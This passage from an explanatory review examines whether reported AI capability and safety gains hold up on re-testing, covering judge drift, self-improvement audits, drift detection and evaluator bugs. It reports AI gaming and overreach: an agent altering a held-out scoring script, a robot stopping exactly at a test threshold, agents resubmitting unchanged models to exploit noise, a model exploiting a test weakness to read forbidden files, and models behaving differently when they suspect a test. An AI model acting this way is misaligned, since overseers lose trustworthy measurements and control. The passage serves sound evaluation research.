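Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only one of the nine models, DeepScaleR, had improved robustly across the tests. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but the re-test showed no significant improvement. Two of the nine models were trained mainly to give shorter answers, so a fairer count is one in seven.

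Even that count depends heavily on what "survived" means. All seven models had a higher average than the starting model on AIME 2024, three had a higher average on all six tests, and one met the researchers' standard. FastCuRL scored higher than DeepScaleR on three of the six tests but did not meet the standard, because its gain did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025, where it was 4.7 points. If we count only the variation between seeds, 4.7 points is about 2.3 standard errors, which would normally be significant, but it may not be once we also include the variation from using only 30 questions.

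Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked solutions, usually from a stronger model, did much better in the re-test. All six models trained this way scored higher than their starting model on all three contest tests. OpenThinker, for example, raised the score from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025. Its successor, OpenThinker2, scored higher still on the contests but lower than OpenThinker on three tests that its developers had not reported.

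Reinforcement learning also produced clear gains when it started from models with less prior training. One method, Oat-Zero, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a 500-question test from 64.3% to 79.4%. As with prompts and reward models, the gain from a training method depends on the model it is applied to.

### A census of self-improvement claims

In a self-improvement loop, an AI system proposes changes to its own prompts, tools, training data or weights, tests each one and keeps those that score well. The loop credits improvements to the changed components automatically, often dozens of times.

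*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) surveyed the evidence for such loops by searching for papers posted by 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of 173 papers, 114 had run a loop and evaluated the result, and 90 of those described their own system as recursively self-improving. Most of the claims concern capability.

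For each study, they distinguished the development score, which the loop uses to choose changes, from an audit, which tests the result outside those choices. In 24 of the 114 studies, the authors themselves reported development gains that carried over to an audit only partly or not at all:

| What the study reported | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development score and audit disagreed about the same systems | 11 | A robotics loop ran for 123 rounds and accepted changes that passed its tests, but the robot never completed the target task |
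| The gain was smaller in the audit, or did not carry over to a different domain | 5 | Accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the tasks used in the loop, but by only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other tests |
| Gains reversed in later rounds or did not recur in other runs | 7 | A finance score fell from 66.1 to 58.3 after one more round |
| Something compromised the audit | 1 | An agent altered the script that scored the held-out tasks |

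The robot's test counted a reach as successful if the arm came within a certain distance of the target, so the robot learned to stop exactly at that distance.

The figure of 24 of 114 is not a failure rate, because in six of the 24 cases the disappointing result came from a comparison method or a discarded variant, not the paper's proposed method. Most studies also lacked the data to show a problem. Of the 90 studies that used the self-improvement label for their own system, 64 did not pair development scores with an audit. Among the other 26, 22 reported a discrepancy and 4 did not.

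That is 85% of the studies with paired data, but this isn't a failure rate either, because researchers may be more likely to discuss both scores when the scores differ. The share among all 90 studies could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the 64 studies without paired data had a discrepancy, to 96%, if all of them did. The coding is also uncertain, since an AI-assisted reading and an independent human coder agreed about this item on only 70% of a random sample of 30 studies (kappa = 0.26).

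Chance alone can make a loop look productive. Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider a loop that tests the original system and then 99 changes, none of which has any effect. It keeps a change whenever it scores higher than the current version. The second system tested has a 1 in 2 chance of scoring higher than everything before it, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

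1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

The final development score is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations too high. Each rate the chatbot team measures has a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so if the team ran such a loop on its system prompt, it would typically accept about four useless changes and report a total gain of 5 points. The false gain is usually smaller if the loop reuses the same requests.

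Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite two studies that report how winning candidates scored in later tests. In one, on a system called Athanor, 19 of 23 winners had a first score higher than the average of their later scores. The winner's curse predicts this shrinkage, but the count doesn't show how many winners were still better than the original system. In the other, loops had selected 11 skills (saved instructions for an agent) by their validation scores, and 9 of them also improved performance on the final test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also cite experiments by Sun and colleagues in which up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under existing evaluation methods were false improvements. A stricter acceptance rule reduced that to zero.

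Only 20 of the 90 studies (22%) audited two or more complete runs of the loop, while 54 (60%) tested the final system on tasks not used for selection. Both shares were lower, at 14% and 45%, in the part of the sample where humans had checked the codes.

Evidence for crediting a particular component was scarcer still. In 26 studies, the authors claimed that the improver, the part of the system that proposes changes, had become better. Only four of those studies ran an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with the same budget. In one of the four, the later improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Another study, whose authors did not make this claim, ran a newly discovered improver and a human-designed one three times each. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and the authors called the result inconclusive.

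### Safety training that held up on a hidden test

The strongest positive evidence concerns safety. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on AI agents that searched for training methods to correct ten kinds of unsafe or unreliable behaviour, including deception, revealing private information, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards).

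For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training program, and trained a model of about 2 to 7 billion parameters for half an hour. It then received a score and tried again, with access to the other agents' results.

The score came from three to five safety tests per behaviour. For each test, a separate program calculated how much of the possible improvement the training had achieved:

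share of the gap closed = (trained score − untrained score)/(1 − untrained score).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them, so a method that did not improve the score on one test got zero overall, however well it did on the others. The program disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

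Each behaviour also had one held-out test. The agents' instructions never mentioned it, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. The agents knew the names of the other tests but never saw the questions. A monitor read the code of each method before training and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

For all ten behaviours, the method with the highest search score also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. If the methods had been useless, and each had an even chance of coming out ahead, the probability of all ten doing so would have been 1 in 1,024. The researchers chose these methods without using the held-out scores, so luck in the search can't explain the result.

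For each behaviour, they then took the leading method with the best held-out score and tested it with Petri, the multi-turn auditing tool, which they had not used to choose the method. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every behaviour and conversation length. In a second check, the methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. This check required a new training run, so it repeated the training as well as the test.

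On re-examination, the trained model was again safer, though not by the same amount. The comparison was between a complete training method and no such training, a bigger change than replacing one reward model with another, and it doesn't show that the winning method was better than the runner-up. The gains found by the search also did not always hold on the hidden test. When the agents optimized for only one test, the result did not generalize.

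The winners' scores on the search tests are less reliable because each winner was the best of roughly 150 methods. The best of 150 equally good methods would score about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average.

This bias affects a comparison with human researchers. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents had about 150 attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

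Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. The researchers' monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One resubmission of an already effective method reached the top three, but none of the flagged attempts became a reported result.

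The researchers also let an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full safety training. Here the search used Petri to choose the best solution, so the 65% is probably somewhat too high.

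### When another judge reaches a different conclusion

A new judge or a second run can reverse the order of two closely matched models or overturn a research finding. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied this in social science, where researchers increasingly use language models to label texts. They used 37 labelling tasks from published datasets to construct 2,361 hypotheses, such as that Conservative election manifestos contain a larger share of economically right-wing sentences than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same statistical test with human labels and with labels from 18 language models under several prompts.

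The chatbot team's comparison has the same form, with answers under the old and new prompts in place of the two parties' manifestos. With the best models, the risk of a wrong conclusion was about 31%, and with small models it was about 50%. Baumann and colleagues define the risk as

½ × share of null hypotheses declared significant + ½ × share of real differences missed or reversed.

A procedure that guessed "no difference" half the time and each direction a quarter of the time would have a risk of 62.5%.

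This formula gives null hypotheses and real differences equal weight, however many of each there are. If a model wrongly declares 20% of null hypotheses significant and misses or reverses 42% of real differences, its risk is 31%. But it will be wrong on roughly 24 of 100 hypotheses if 80 are null, and on roughly 38 if only 20 are null. A risk of 31% therefore doesn't mean that 31% of published conclusions are false.

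Missing a real difference was the more common error, as expected when labelling mistakes blur the contrast between two groups. When a language model's labels did show a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 41% to 77% on average. Error rates approached 70% for results near the significance threshold, partly because a p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with a model's labels count as opposite conclusions despite nearly the same evidence. The chatbot team's unpaired result, with a p-value of about 0.08, is also near the threshold, where such errors are common.

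The choice of model and prompt also lets a researcher cheat. By picking from the combinations in the study, someone could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the null hypotheses and reversed the direction of 68.3% of the real differences. Human labels offer some protection, and using just 100 of them with no model labels kept the false-positive rate at around 10%. But small samples also miss real differences, and even with 1,000 human labels the overall risk of error was about 20%.

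*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) re-examined four published findings from a wargame about the aftermath of a security incident involving AI agents. Players propose actions and state their chances of success, an adjudicator turns those chances into a target number, and a 20-sided die decides the outcome. The original game used fixed rules to set the target. Epstein kept the same 378 actions and dice rolls from nine games but replaced the fixed rules with five set-ups that each used a single AI judge and with a panel of four judges, then reran four of the single-judge set-ups.

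| Published finding | Rulings it rests on | Games with this result, as published | Under six new adjudicators | In four second runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A condition on releasing future agents is adopted | 190 | 9 of 9 | 9 | 8–9 |
| Outside investigators gain access | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| The next generation of agents resumes the work | 15 | 6 of 9 | 6–9 | 6–7 |
| Investigators name a weakness in their evidence | 11 | 8 of 9 | 7–8 | 7–8 |

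Only the first finding had the same count under all six new adjudicators, and even that changed by one game in a second run. The third finding was the least stable, with a higher count under four of the six. When the judges ruled again on the same actions, the count changed every time and usually went down, so part of the earlier increase was noise and not a sign that AI judges are more generous than the rules.

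The panel changed 40 of the 378 outcomes but raised the number of successful actions by only 8, so the totals hid much of the change. Epstein recommends counting the rulings that each conclusion depends on, because a finding that depends on only a few is easier to overturn. That reason is a hypothesis based on only four findings, and the finding with 11 rulings was steadier than the one with 15. The count is still easy to make, and for the chatbot team's gain it is 24, the number of requests whose verdicts differed.

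This experiment doesn't show which rulings were right. It also holds the players' actions fixed, although real players would have responded to different outcomes.

A re-test can confirm one part of a gain and not another. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) re-tested their own system, in which five AI agents work together to answer questions about Korean policy reports. They compared it with a simpler system on 100 questions. On a scale from 0 to 2, its answers scored 0.226 points higher for completeness (95% interval 0.115 to 0.344), and human raters also found them more complete. Its correctness score was higher by 0.060 when the judge saw records of the agents' work, but lower by 0.010 when the judge saw only the answers, and lower by 0.118 when a different model wrote the answers.

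The gain in completeness was real, but most of the agents probably weren't responsible for it. Simplified versions without the planning, selection and checking steps improved completeness by a similar amount, while the full system made at least 3.4 times as many model calls. A team that compared only the full system with the simple one would have wrongly credited those steps with the improvement.

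### Why these counts do not give a survival rate

The table lists the results that come closest to measuring how often published gains hold up when re-examined. It includes Fukui's safety-prefix test, which two models passed in a pilot but failed in the main experiment.

| Re-test | Subject | What counted as survival | Result | Selection of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods from automated researchers (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) | Safety | Safer than the untrained model on a held-out test | 10 of 10 | Best of about 150 methods for each of ten well-studied behaviours |
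| Safety prefix (Fukui) | Safety | More than 1.2 times as many protective words as without the prefix | 0 of 4 model–language pairs | Two models that had passed a small pilot |
| Reinforcement learning on a distilled model (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | Capability | Robust, significant gains across tests | 1 of 9, or 1 of 7 that aimed at accuracy | Public models built from the same starting model |
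| Supervised fine-tuning (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | Capability | Higher average on all three contest tests | 6 of 6 | Public models built by fine-tuning on worked solutions |
| Athanor's winners (cited by Chen, Zhu and Zheng) | Capability | First score no higher than the average of later ones | 4 of 23 | Best candidates from searches |
| Selected skills (cited by Chen, Zhu and Zheng) | Capability | Better performance on the final test | 9 of 11 | Skills with the best validation scores |
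| Self-improvement census (Chen, Zhu and Zheng) | Mostly capability | No reported gap between development gains and an audit | 24 of 114 reported a gap; most others lacked the data | Papers that used a particular phrase |
| Multi-agent question answering (Khoeurn and colleagues) | Capability | Advantage persists under other ways of grading | 1 of 2 criteria | One system, re-tested by its developers |
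| Wargame findings (Epstein) | Neither | Same count under six new adjudicators | 1 of 4, or 0 of 4 with second runs | All findings from one exercise |
| Social-science hypotheses (Baumann and colleagues) | Neither | Same conclusion as with human labels | Risk of error 31–50%, not a simple share | 2,361 hypotheses constructed for the study |

A survival rate pooled across these rows would not predict what will happen to the next safety swap, because it depends on which studies someone happened to run. The rate is 11 out of 19 (58%) for the ten safety methods and nine reinforcement-learning models, and 17 out of 25 (68%) when the six fine-tuned models are included.

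The standards also differ too much for the results to be compared directly. The automated researchers' methods only had to beat an untrained model, while the reinforcement-learning models had to show significant gains across several tests. All seven models that aimed at accuracy would have passed under the looser standard of a higher average on AIME 2024. Athanor's row measures whether scores shrank, so a candidate could fail by that standard and still be a large improvement.

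How the cases were selected biases the counts in different directions. Fukui's pilot was small, which made a later failure more likely, while the automated researchers chose from about 150 methods, which gave them a better chance of finding one that worked. The census depends on what authors chose to report about their own systems.

The cases within a row aren't independent, either. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared all nine reinforcement-learning models with one starting model on the same questions. If that model's average was a few points too high by chance, all nine gains would look too small. The four wargame findings come from the same nine games, so one unusual game could affect several findings.

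## Live systems and leaderboards whose evaluators change

A team that retests a published gain can choose its judge, but a team that monitors a live chatbot often has less control. Its judge is usually another company's model, which the provider may update without notice. If the share of responses judged harmful falls in the week after the team deploys a new system prompt, the prompt may have worked, or the judge may have become more lenient.

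Scale, a company that builds and tests AI agents for businesses, describes this problem in an undated post about its own data. When it repeated the same test of a chatbot for students, the results changed by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. The test covered behaviors such as staying on topic and resisting jailbreaks, and the results were unstable with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Scale suggests that the causes are providers' frequent changes to their models and the batch-dependent routing described earlier. At a flip rate of 5%, random flips alone would rarely cause a 10-point swing on a test with more than about 20 items.

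Scale now combines the verdicts of three judges whose prompts are worded slightly differently, and reports that this cut the variance by at least half. But halving the variance reduces the typical swing by only 29%, so swings of 10–15% would become about 7–11%. These are still larger than the 5% gain that Scale considers likely from a single small change.

### Detecting a changed judge with fixed answers

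*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell a change in the system from a change in the judge. The method starts with an ordinary live monitor, in which a cheap judge scores every answer as it arrives and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a random sample (30% in the main experiment). A running test combines the two sets of scores and raises an alarm if quality seems to have fallen. On its own, this alarm doesn't show whether the answers got worse or the strong judge got stricter.

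Li therefore adds an anchor set, here 200 stored answers that people have already scored. After every five new answers, the current strong judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor. The stored answers and their human scores stay fixed even when the chatbot is updated, so apart from random noise, only a change in the judge can change the gap between its scores and the human ones.

A second running test watches that gap. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds that the judge has become more lenient. Each new anchor score multiplies the gambler's money by

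1 + λ(*g* − *g*₀),

where *g* is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *g*₀ is its average before monitoring began. The size of the bet, λ, can depend only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1 and the gambler has no way to gain an advantage. If the judge has become more lenient, *g* tends to exceed *g*₀ and the money grows. A second gambler bets that the judge has become stricter.

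Ville's inequality is a theorem that implies a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever turning $1 into $100, however long the game lasts. Li's judge scored five qualities of each answer, such as correctness, so there were ten gamblers, two for each quality. An alarm that sounds when any of them reaches $100 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever sounding falsely. The test on new answers uses similar bets, with a separate one for each combination of topic and quality, because the overall average can hide a decline in one topic.

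A stricter judge also lowers the scores of new answers, so both tests may raise an alarm, and the test on new answers may do so first. Li's rule therefore includes a waiting period after an alarm on new answers. The verdict is "judge" if the anchor test raises an alarm first or during this period, "system" if the period ends without an anchor alarm, and "none" if neither test ever raises an alarm.

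To try the method, Li built streams of 1,200 answers from a public dataset of chatbot answers and made a change after the 300th. The table gives the verdicts for 60 streams of each kind, with a waiting period of 300 answers:

| What changed | "None" | "System" | "Judge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| The system got worse | 17 | 41 | 2 |
| The judge became a different Gemini model | 0 | 0 | 60 |
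| The judge received a stricter prompt | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| The judge received a stricter prompt and the system got worse | 0 | 7 | 53 |

In the third row, which simulates a silent version change, the rule gave the right verdict all 60 times. Li's comparison with other methods puts the detection rate at 97%, so two of those alarms probably came before the change. Detection was also slow, with a median delay of 498 answers.

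For the stricter prompt, the verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 streams, and Li counts all of these as correct. In 53 of them the system had also got worse, so the team would learn that it couldn't trust its quality alarm, but not that the alarm was partly right. Li chose this rule because a changed judge makes the test on new answers unreliable. The method doesn't try to separate two changes that happen together, which would require a planned experiment that grades the old and new answers with both judges.

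The results depend on how often the judge re-scores the anchors. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring per 20 answers, the method detected the version change in only 4 of 60 streams. When Li made the judge harsher and used this smaller budget with a short waiting period, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 streams. The full arrangement cost about two thirds as much as having the strong judge score every answer. On a second dataset, of text summaries, it detected the version change in 50 of 60 streams and returned the verdict "judge" for all 120 strict-prompt streams.

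### Anchor sets and credited safety gains

Li's monitor looks for declines, while a team that credits a safety gain is looking at an improvement. The new Gemini judge was more lenient on four of the five qualities, so it was unlikely to set off a false alarm about a decline, which partly explains why that row has no "system" verdicts. A monitor that looked for improvements would be more prone to false results. On those four qualities, the new judge raised the average score by 2 to 7 points out of 100 with no change in the answers, about as much as the chatbot team's 3-point gain. The anchor test would still work, because it looks for changes in both directions.

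A safety team would have to include borderline answers among its anchors, because judges mostly change their verdicts on those. If the anchors were all plain refusals, their verdicts would hardly change under a new judge. Li's test also pools all topics, so it is less sensitive to a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as copyright.

Anchors also can't reveal the style bias described earlier, because their scores don't change when the judge stays the same. The team still needs human labels for answers written under the new prompt.

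### Why repeated checks produce false alarms

Li also tried what the paper describes as standard practice, an ordinary significance test on the most recent anchor scores, repeated after each new score. With the usual 5% threshold, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting test. In 16 of the 60 streams where the judge did change, the ordinary test raised its alarm before the change.

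The 5% threshold limits the false alarms from one test. A team that runs *k* independent tests and reacts to the first significant one has a false-alarm probability of

1 − 0.95^*k*,

which is 40% for 10 tests and 75% for 27. Each of Li's streams contained about 240 anchor scores, but neighbouring tests shared most of their data, so together they produced about as many false alarms as 27 independent ones.

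Using all the data collected so far, instead of a recent window, slows the increase but doesn't stop it. Suppose the chatbot team compares its old and new prompts after each tenth of the planned requests, using all results so far. If the prompts are equally safe, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19%. With unlimited checks, that chance approaches 100%, because random variation eventually carries the running result past any fixed threshold. A team does the same kind of testing when it watches a dashboard after a swap and announces a gain on the first day the result is significant.

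The betting test avoids the problem because Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm across the whole stream, so the team can check the results after every answer and stop at any time. A team can also use streams in which nothing changed to set a higher threshold. Li did this with an older change-detection method, which then raised false alarms in 8% of unchanged streams but detected the new Gemini judge in only 8% of the streams where it appeared.

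### A robot-safety leaderboard that penalised success

Ordinary code can also change an evaluation. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) examines VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard for models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The leaderboard reports how often each model completes its tasks and a safety cost, which is supposed to be lower for safer robots. The safety cost rises when, for example, the robot's gripper hits an obstacle or an object falls.

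The developers revised the evaluator in July 2026 and labelled the revision a "non-breaking" bug fix. The old version decided whether an object had fallen by comparing its position with a stored starting position, but the stored position was often wrong. In one group of tasks, the stored orientation came from a random placement that the software had already discarded. In another, the stored height was about 7 cm too high.

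Jiang exposed the error by running the evaluator on a robot that never moved. The old version counted teapots as fallen in 87% of trials, and it counted every object in the group with the wrong heights as fallen every time. The new version counted no objects as fallen in 5,720 checks.

The old evaluator also checked for falls only when the robot completed its task. A model therefore paid the false penalty each time it succeeded and avoided it by failing. Jiang scored identical robot movements from two models with both evaluators:

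| Model | Tasks completed | Average cost, old evaluator | Average cost, new evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 89% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| SmolVLA | 36% | 3.9 | 15.3 |

π₀ looked more dangerous than SmolVLA under the old evaluator. Its cost per completed task was lower (7.1 against 10.2), but it completed about two and a half times as many tasks. Without the fall penalty, the two models' costs were almost equal. Jiang had seen the reversal in earlier data, and planned this comparison before running it on new attempts.

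If π₀'s developer had replaced a component between the two evaluator versions, the change of evaluator alone could have made π₀'s safety cost appear to fall by 83%. The same change would have almost quadrupled SmolVLA's measured safety cost. Comparing only scores from the old evaluator would also have been unreliable, because a component that helped a robot finish more tasks would have seemed to make it more dangerous.

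Most of the leaderboard's scores still seem to come from the old code. On one test, a quirk of that code makes the cost exactly ten times the success rate, and 26 of the 30 published entries fit this pattern. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the old evaluator produced those scores, and nobody has re-scored the entries. Jiang modelled how the rankings for the tasks in the table would change if the false penalties were removed. Six pairs of entries changed places under every assumption the published data allowed, and 93 changed places under the model's central estimates. The version of the software that users install by default still contains the faulty check.

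The new evaluator has not been shown to measure safety well. It adds cost for every step in which the gripper touches an obstacle and for falls in failed attempts, so models that fail more tend to accumulate more cost. Failed attempts accounted for almost all of the gap between π₀ and SmolVLA under the new evaluator. Jiang does not treat either ordering as a safety ranking.

### Intervals, repeats and judges in Anthropic's reports

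Developers can avoid some of these errors by testing old and new models with the same version of an evaluation. Anthropic partly does this in its reports, but its evaluations have changed considerably between reports.

When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it published scores for 14 models on 111 scenarios, with error bars, and called the evaluation "very provisional". For the next version, described in *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic rewrote existing scenarios and added 70 new ones, along with a filter that made the auditor redo unrealistic messages. It also used three judge models that had not been released in October. A model's scores under the two versions are therefore not comparable.

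Anthropic tested ten models with the rewriting and the filter, separately and together, to measure their effects. Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the conversations, Anthropic concluded that this was probably because the changes had made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, so some models missed them. Anyone who compared an older model's original score with its successor's score on the new version could have mistaken this drop for safer behaviour.

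The main Petri 2.0 results have 95% confidence intervals. Two auditors each ran every scenario once with each model, and the three judges each scored every conversation once. That gives 1,086 scores per model from 362 conversations, so an interval that treated the scores as independent would be too narrow. Because no auditor repeated a scenario with the same model, the results also can't separate the auditor's influence from chance differences between conversations.

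Petri changed again in May 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that version 3.0 lets researchers adjust the auditor and the system under test separately. This should make it easier to keep the auditor fixed when they swap a component.

Anthropic's system cards also report results from a larger automated audit. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes about 4,100 audit sessions per model, from about 2,100 scenarios. The audit of Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year had 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary. Anthropic warns in the September card that absolute scores are often hard to interpret because they depend on the choice of scenarios. Comparisons within one card are therefore safer than comparisons between cards.

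The card is more explicit about its evaluator when it compares how often models cheated or lied about their work during training. One judge model graded every measurement, the chart shows 95% intervals, and Anthropic warns that the models trained on different mixes of tasks. The mix can affect results, as a related measure shows. A classifier for misuse of passwords and other credentials never flagged Mythos 5.1 on a fixed set of older tasks, but it flagged 0.43% of episodes over the model's full training mix, which included newer tasks.

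A newer model may also recognise the test more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure based on readings of a model's internal activity. Anthropic's judge found that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a substantive choice, in 43% of audit conversations, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If the model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, part of any measured improvement may not carry over to real users, even if the judge and scenarios stay the same.

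### When the users or other safeguards change

Li's method counts a change in the incoming requests as a change in the system, so a "system" verdict would not show that the swapped component caused the change. Suppose that, under both the chatbot's old and new prompts, risky requests draw harmful answers 32% of the time and ordinary requests 2% of the time. If risky requests make up 20% of traffic, the overall harmful share is 8%. If their share drops to 10%, perhaps because some persistent users have given up, the harmful share falls to 5%, even though the judge has not changed and the new prompt has had no effect.

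Anthropic acknowledges a similar uncertainty in the September card. Its monitoring of internal use suggested that Fable 5.1 might be slightly more likely than its predecessor to misrepresent what a user wanted when instructing other agents. Anthropic says changes to its internal safeguards and to those agents' instructions could explain the difference instead.

Even a formal test can have this problem if someone repairs it between models. An outside partner found that Fable 5.1 had used a weakness in a test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach, and that Fable 5 had done the same earlier. The partner fixed the weakness before testing Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic notes that it has no evidence of what Opus 5 would have done in the same situation.

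To learn whether a new prompt lowered the share of harmful answers that real users receive, a team has to run the old and new prompts during the same period and assign conversations to them at random. If it only has records from before and after the change, it can regrade the stored answers with one judge and compare similar kinds of requests from the two periods. But it can't recover the answers that later users would have received under the old prompt.

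## Experimental designs that can support the credit

A team can avoid most of the errors described so far by planning the comparison before running it. The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| State the effect to estimate and the smallest gain that matters | Reporting whichever outcome happened to improve |
| Run a no-change control | Mistaking noise or a fault in the pipeline for an effect |
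| Run a small pilot to find the largest source of variance | Repeating the wrong part of the test |
| Choose what to repeat, and how often | Running a test too small to detect the gain, or claiming more than the repeats cover |
| Test old and new on the same items, interleaved in time | Crediting the swap with easier items or a change in the server or judge |
| Analyse paired differences, with related items grouped | Counting the same evidence several times |
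| Confirm the chosen version on unseen items | Reporting the winner's luck as part of its gain |

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) carries out nearly the whole sequence. The study measured how fine-tuning on harmful medical advice changed two small models' behaviour on unrelated questions, such as whether they would accept being shut down. Kaplan changed the training data instead of a reward model or prompt, but the same design works for a component swap.

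### Deciding what to measure

The chatbot team could define its effect as the difference between the two prompts in the share of answers that people would call harmful, on requests like those in the test, with the current model at its normal settings. Because this definition refers to people's judgements, the team has to correct for the judge's errors. The interval also has to include uncertainty from the choice of requests, since the definition covers more than the requests in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full NIST report on this distinction, recommends that evaluators state which kind of performance they are estimating.

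The definition should also name the behaviour. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour, and the overall score did not change even though the scores for two kinds clearly did. Looking only at the overall score would have missed both changes. Because picking those two after seeing the results would have exaggerated the changes, Kaplan wrote new questions for both before measuring them again.

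The team has to make a practical decision about the smallest gain that matters. It might decide that a gain of less than 1 point doesn't justify a longer prompt, and that it won't accept a rise of more than half a point in refusals of harmless requests. These limits determine how large the experiment has to be.

### Running the old version against itself

In a no-change control, the team runs the old version twice through the full pipeline and analyses the results as if the second run were the new version. Kaplan did this for 40 model versions. On questions about seeking extra resources or influence, two samples from the same version typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% intervals for these differences excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. If they had excluded zero in 10 cases, the error bars would have been too narrow.

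A single control can reveal a large fault but not how often false gains occur. Xu and colleagues needed about nine tests of an untrained model before their estimate of the false gain settled. A team can gather more controls with little extra work by rerunning the old version whenever it tests a new one.

The control also has to cover the conditions that will differ in the real comparison. Kaplan found that scores for the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. Two samples taken together on one server would not show this variation. If the team plans to test the new prompt on a different day or after a restart, it should separate its control runs in the same way.

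### Using a pilot to decide what to repeat

Whether it is better to add questions or to repeat existing ones depends on where the noise comes from. NIST compares two reasoning tasks on which a set of models scored about 83% on average. On questions about tables of data, the models answered each question fairly consistently across repeats, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical arguments, the models were less consistent across repeats, and the questions varied less in difficulty. Adding questions would therefore help most with the tables, while repeating questions would help relatively more with the arguments.

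Kaplan and Messing reached different conclusions about how much the judge matters because they measured different things. Kaplan had one judge grade the same answers twice, which measures only the judge's randomness. The judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison, and Kaplan concluded that more questions would help more than a better judge. Messing used several judges, which also measures how much they disagree, and found that judges were the largest source of uncertainty in a safety score. A pilot therefore has to vary every part of the pipeline that the team suspects, including the judge.

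The pilot can be small. A few dozen requests, answered twice under each prompt and graded by two or three judges, would give a rough split. In one of Messing's checks, a small sample led to the same broad recommendations as a run eight times as large. On a multiple-choice test with the same budget, asking every question three times gave between 1.6 and 2.4 times the error of a plan based on a pilot.

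The team can then calculate how many requests it needs. Miller gives the formula for a paired comparison. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, it is

*n* = 7.84 × (ω² + σ²(old)/*K* + σ²(new)/*K*)/Δ².

Here Δ is the true gain and *K* is the number of answers to each request under each prompt. The term ω² is the variance across requests of the true difference between the prompts. The two σ² terms measure how much the score for one request varies when the model answers it again. The 7.84 is the square of the 2.8 standard errors used earlier to plan training runs.

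In the chatbot's paired example, where 24 of the 400 verdicts differed, the bracketed term is about 0.059. Detecting a 3-point gain then takes about 515 requests if both prompts are tested on the same ones, or about 1,055 per prompt if each has its own. Detecting a 1-point gain takes about 4,600 shared requests. Sampling more answers per question helps when the model is inconsistent. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing *K* from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

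The formula leaves out noise shared by all the results from a single run, so the team has to repeat every stage that its claim covers. For a claim about a reward model, that includes training.

### Testing both versions at the same time

If the team tests the old prompt on Monday and the new one on Thursday, any change in the provider's servers or the judge between the two tests becomes part of the measured gain. To prevent this, the team can send each request under both prompts within a short time, in random order, and then shuffle the answers before the judge grades them. A change partway through testing or grading would then affect both prompts about equally, so most of its effect would cancel out when the team compares them.

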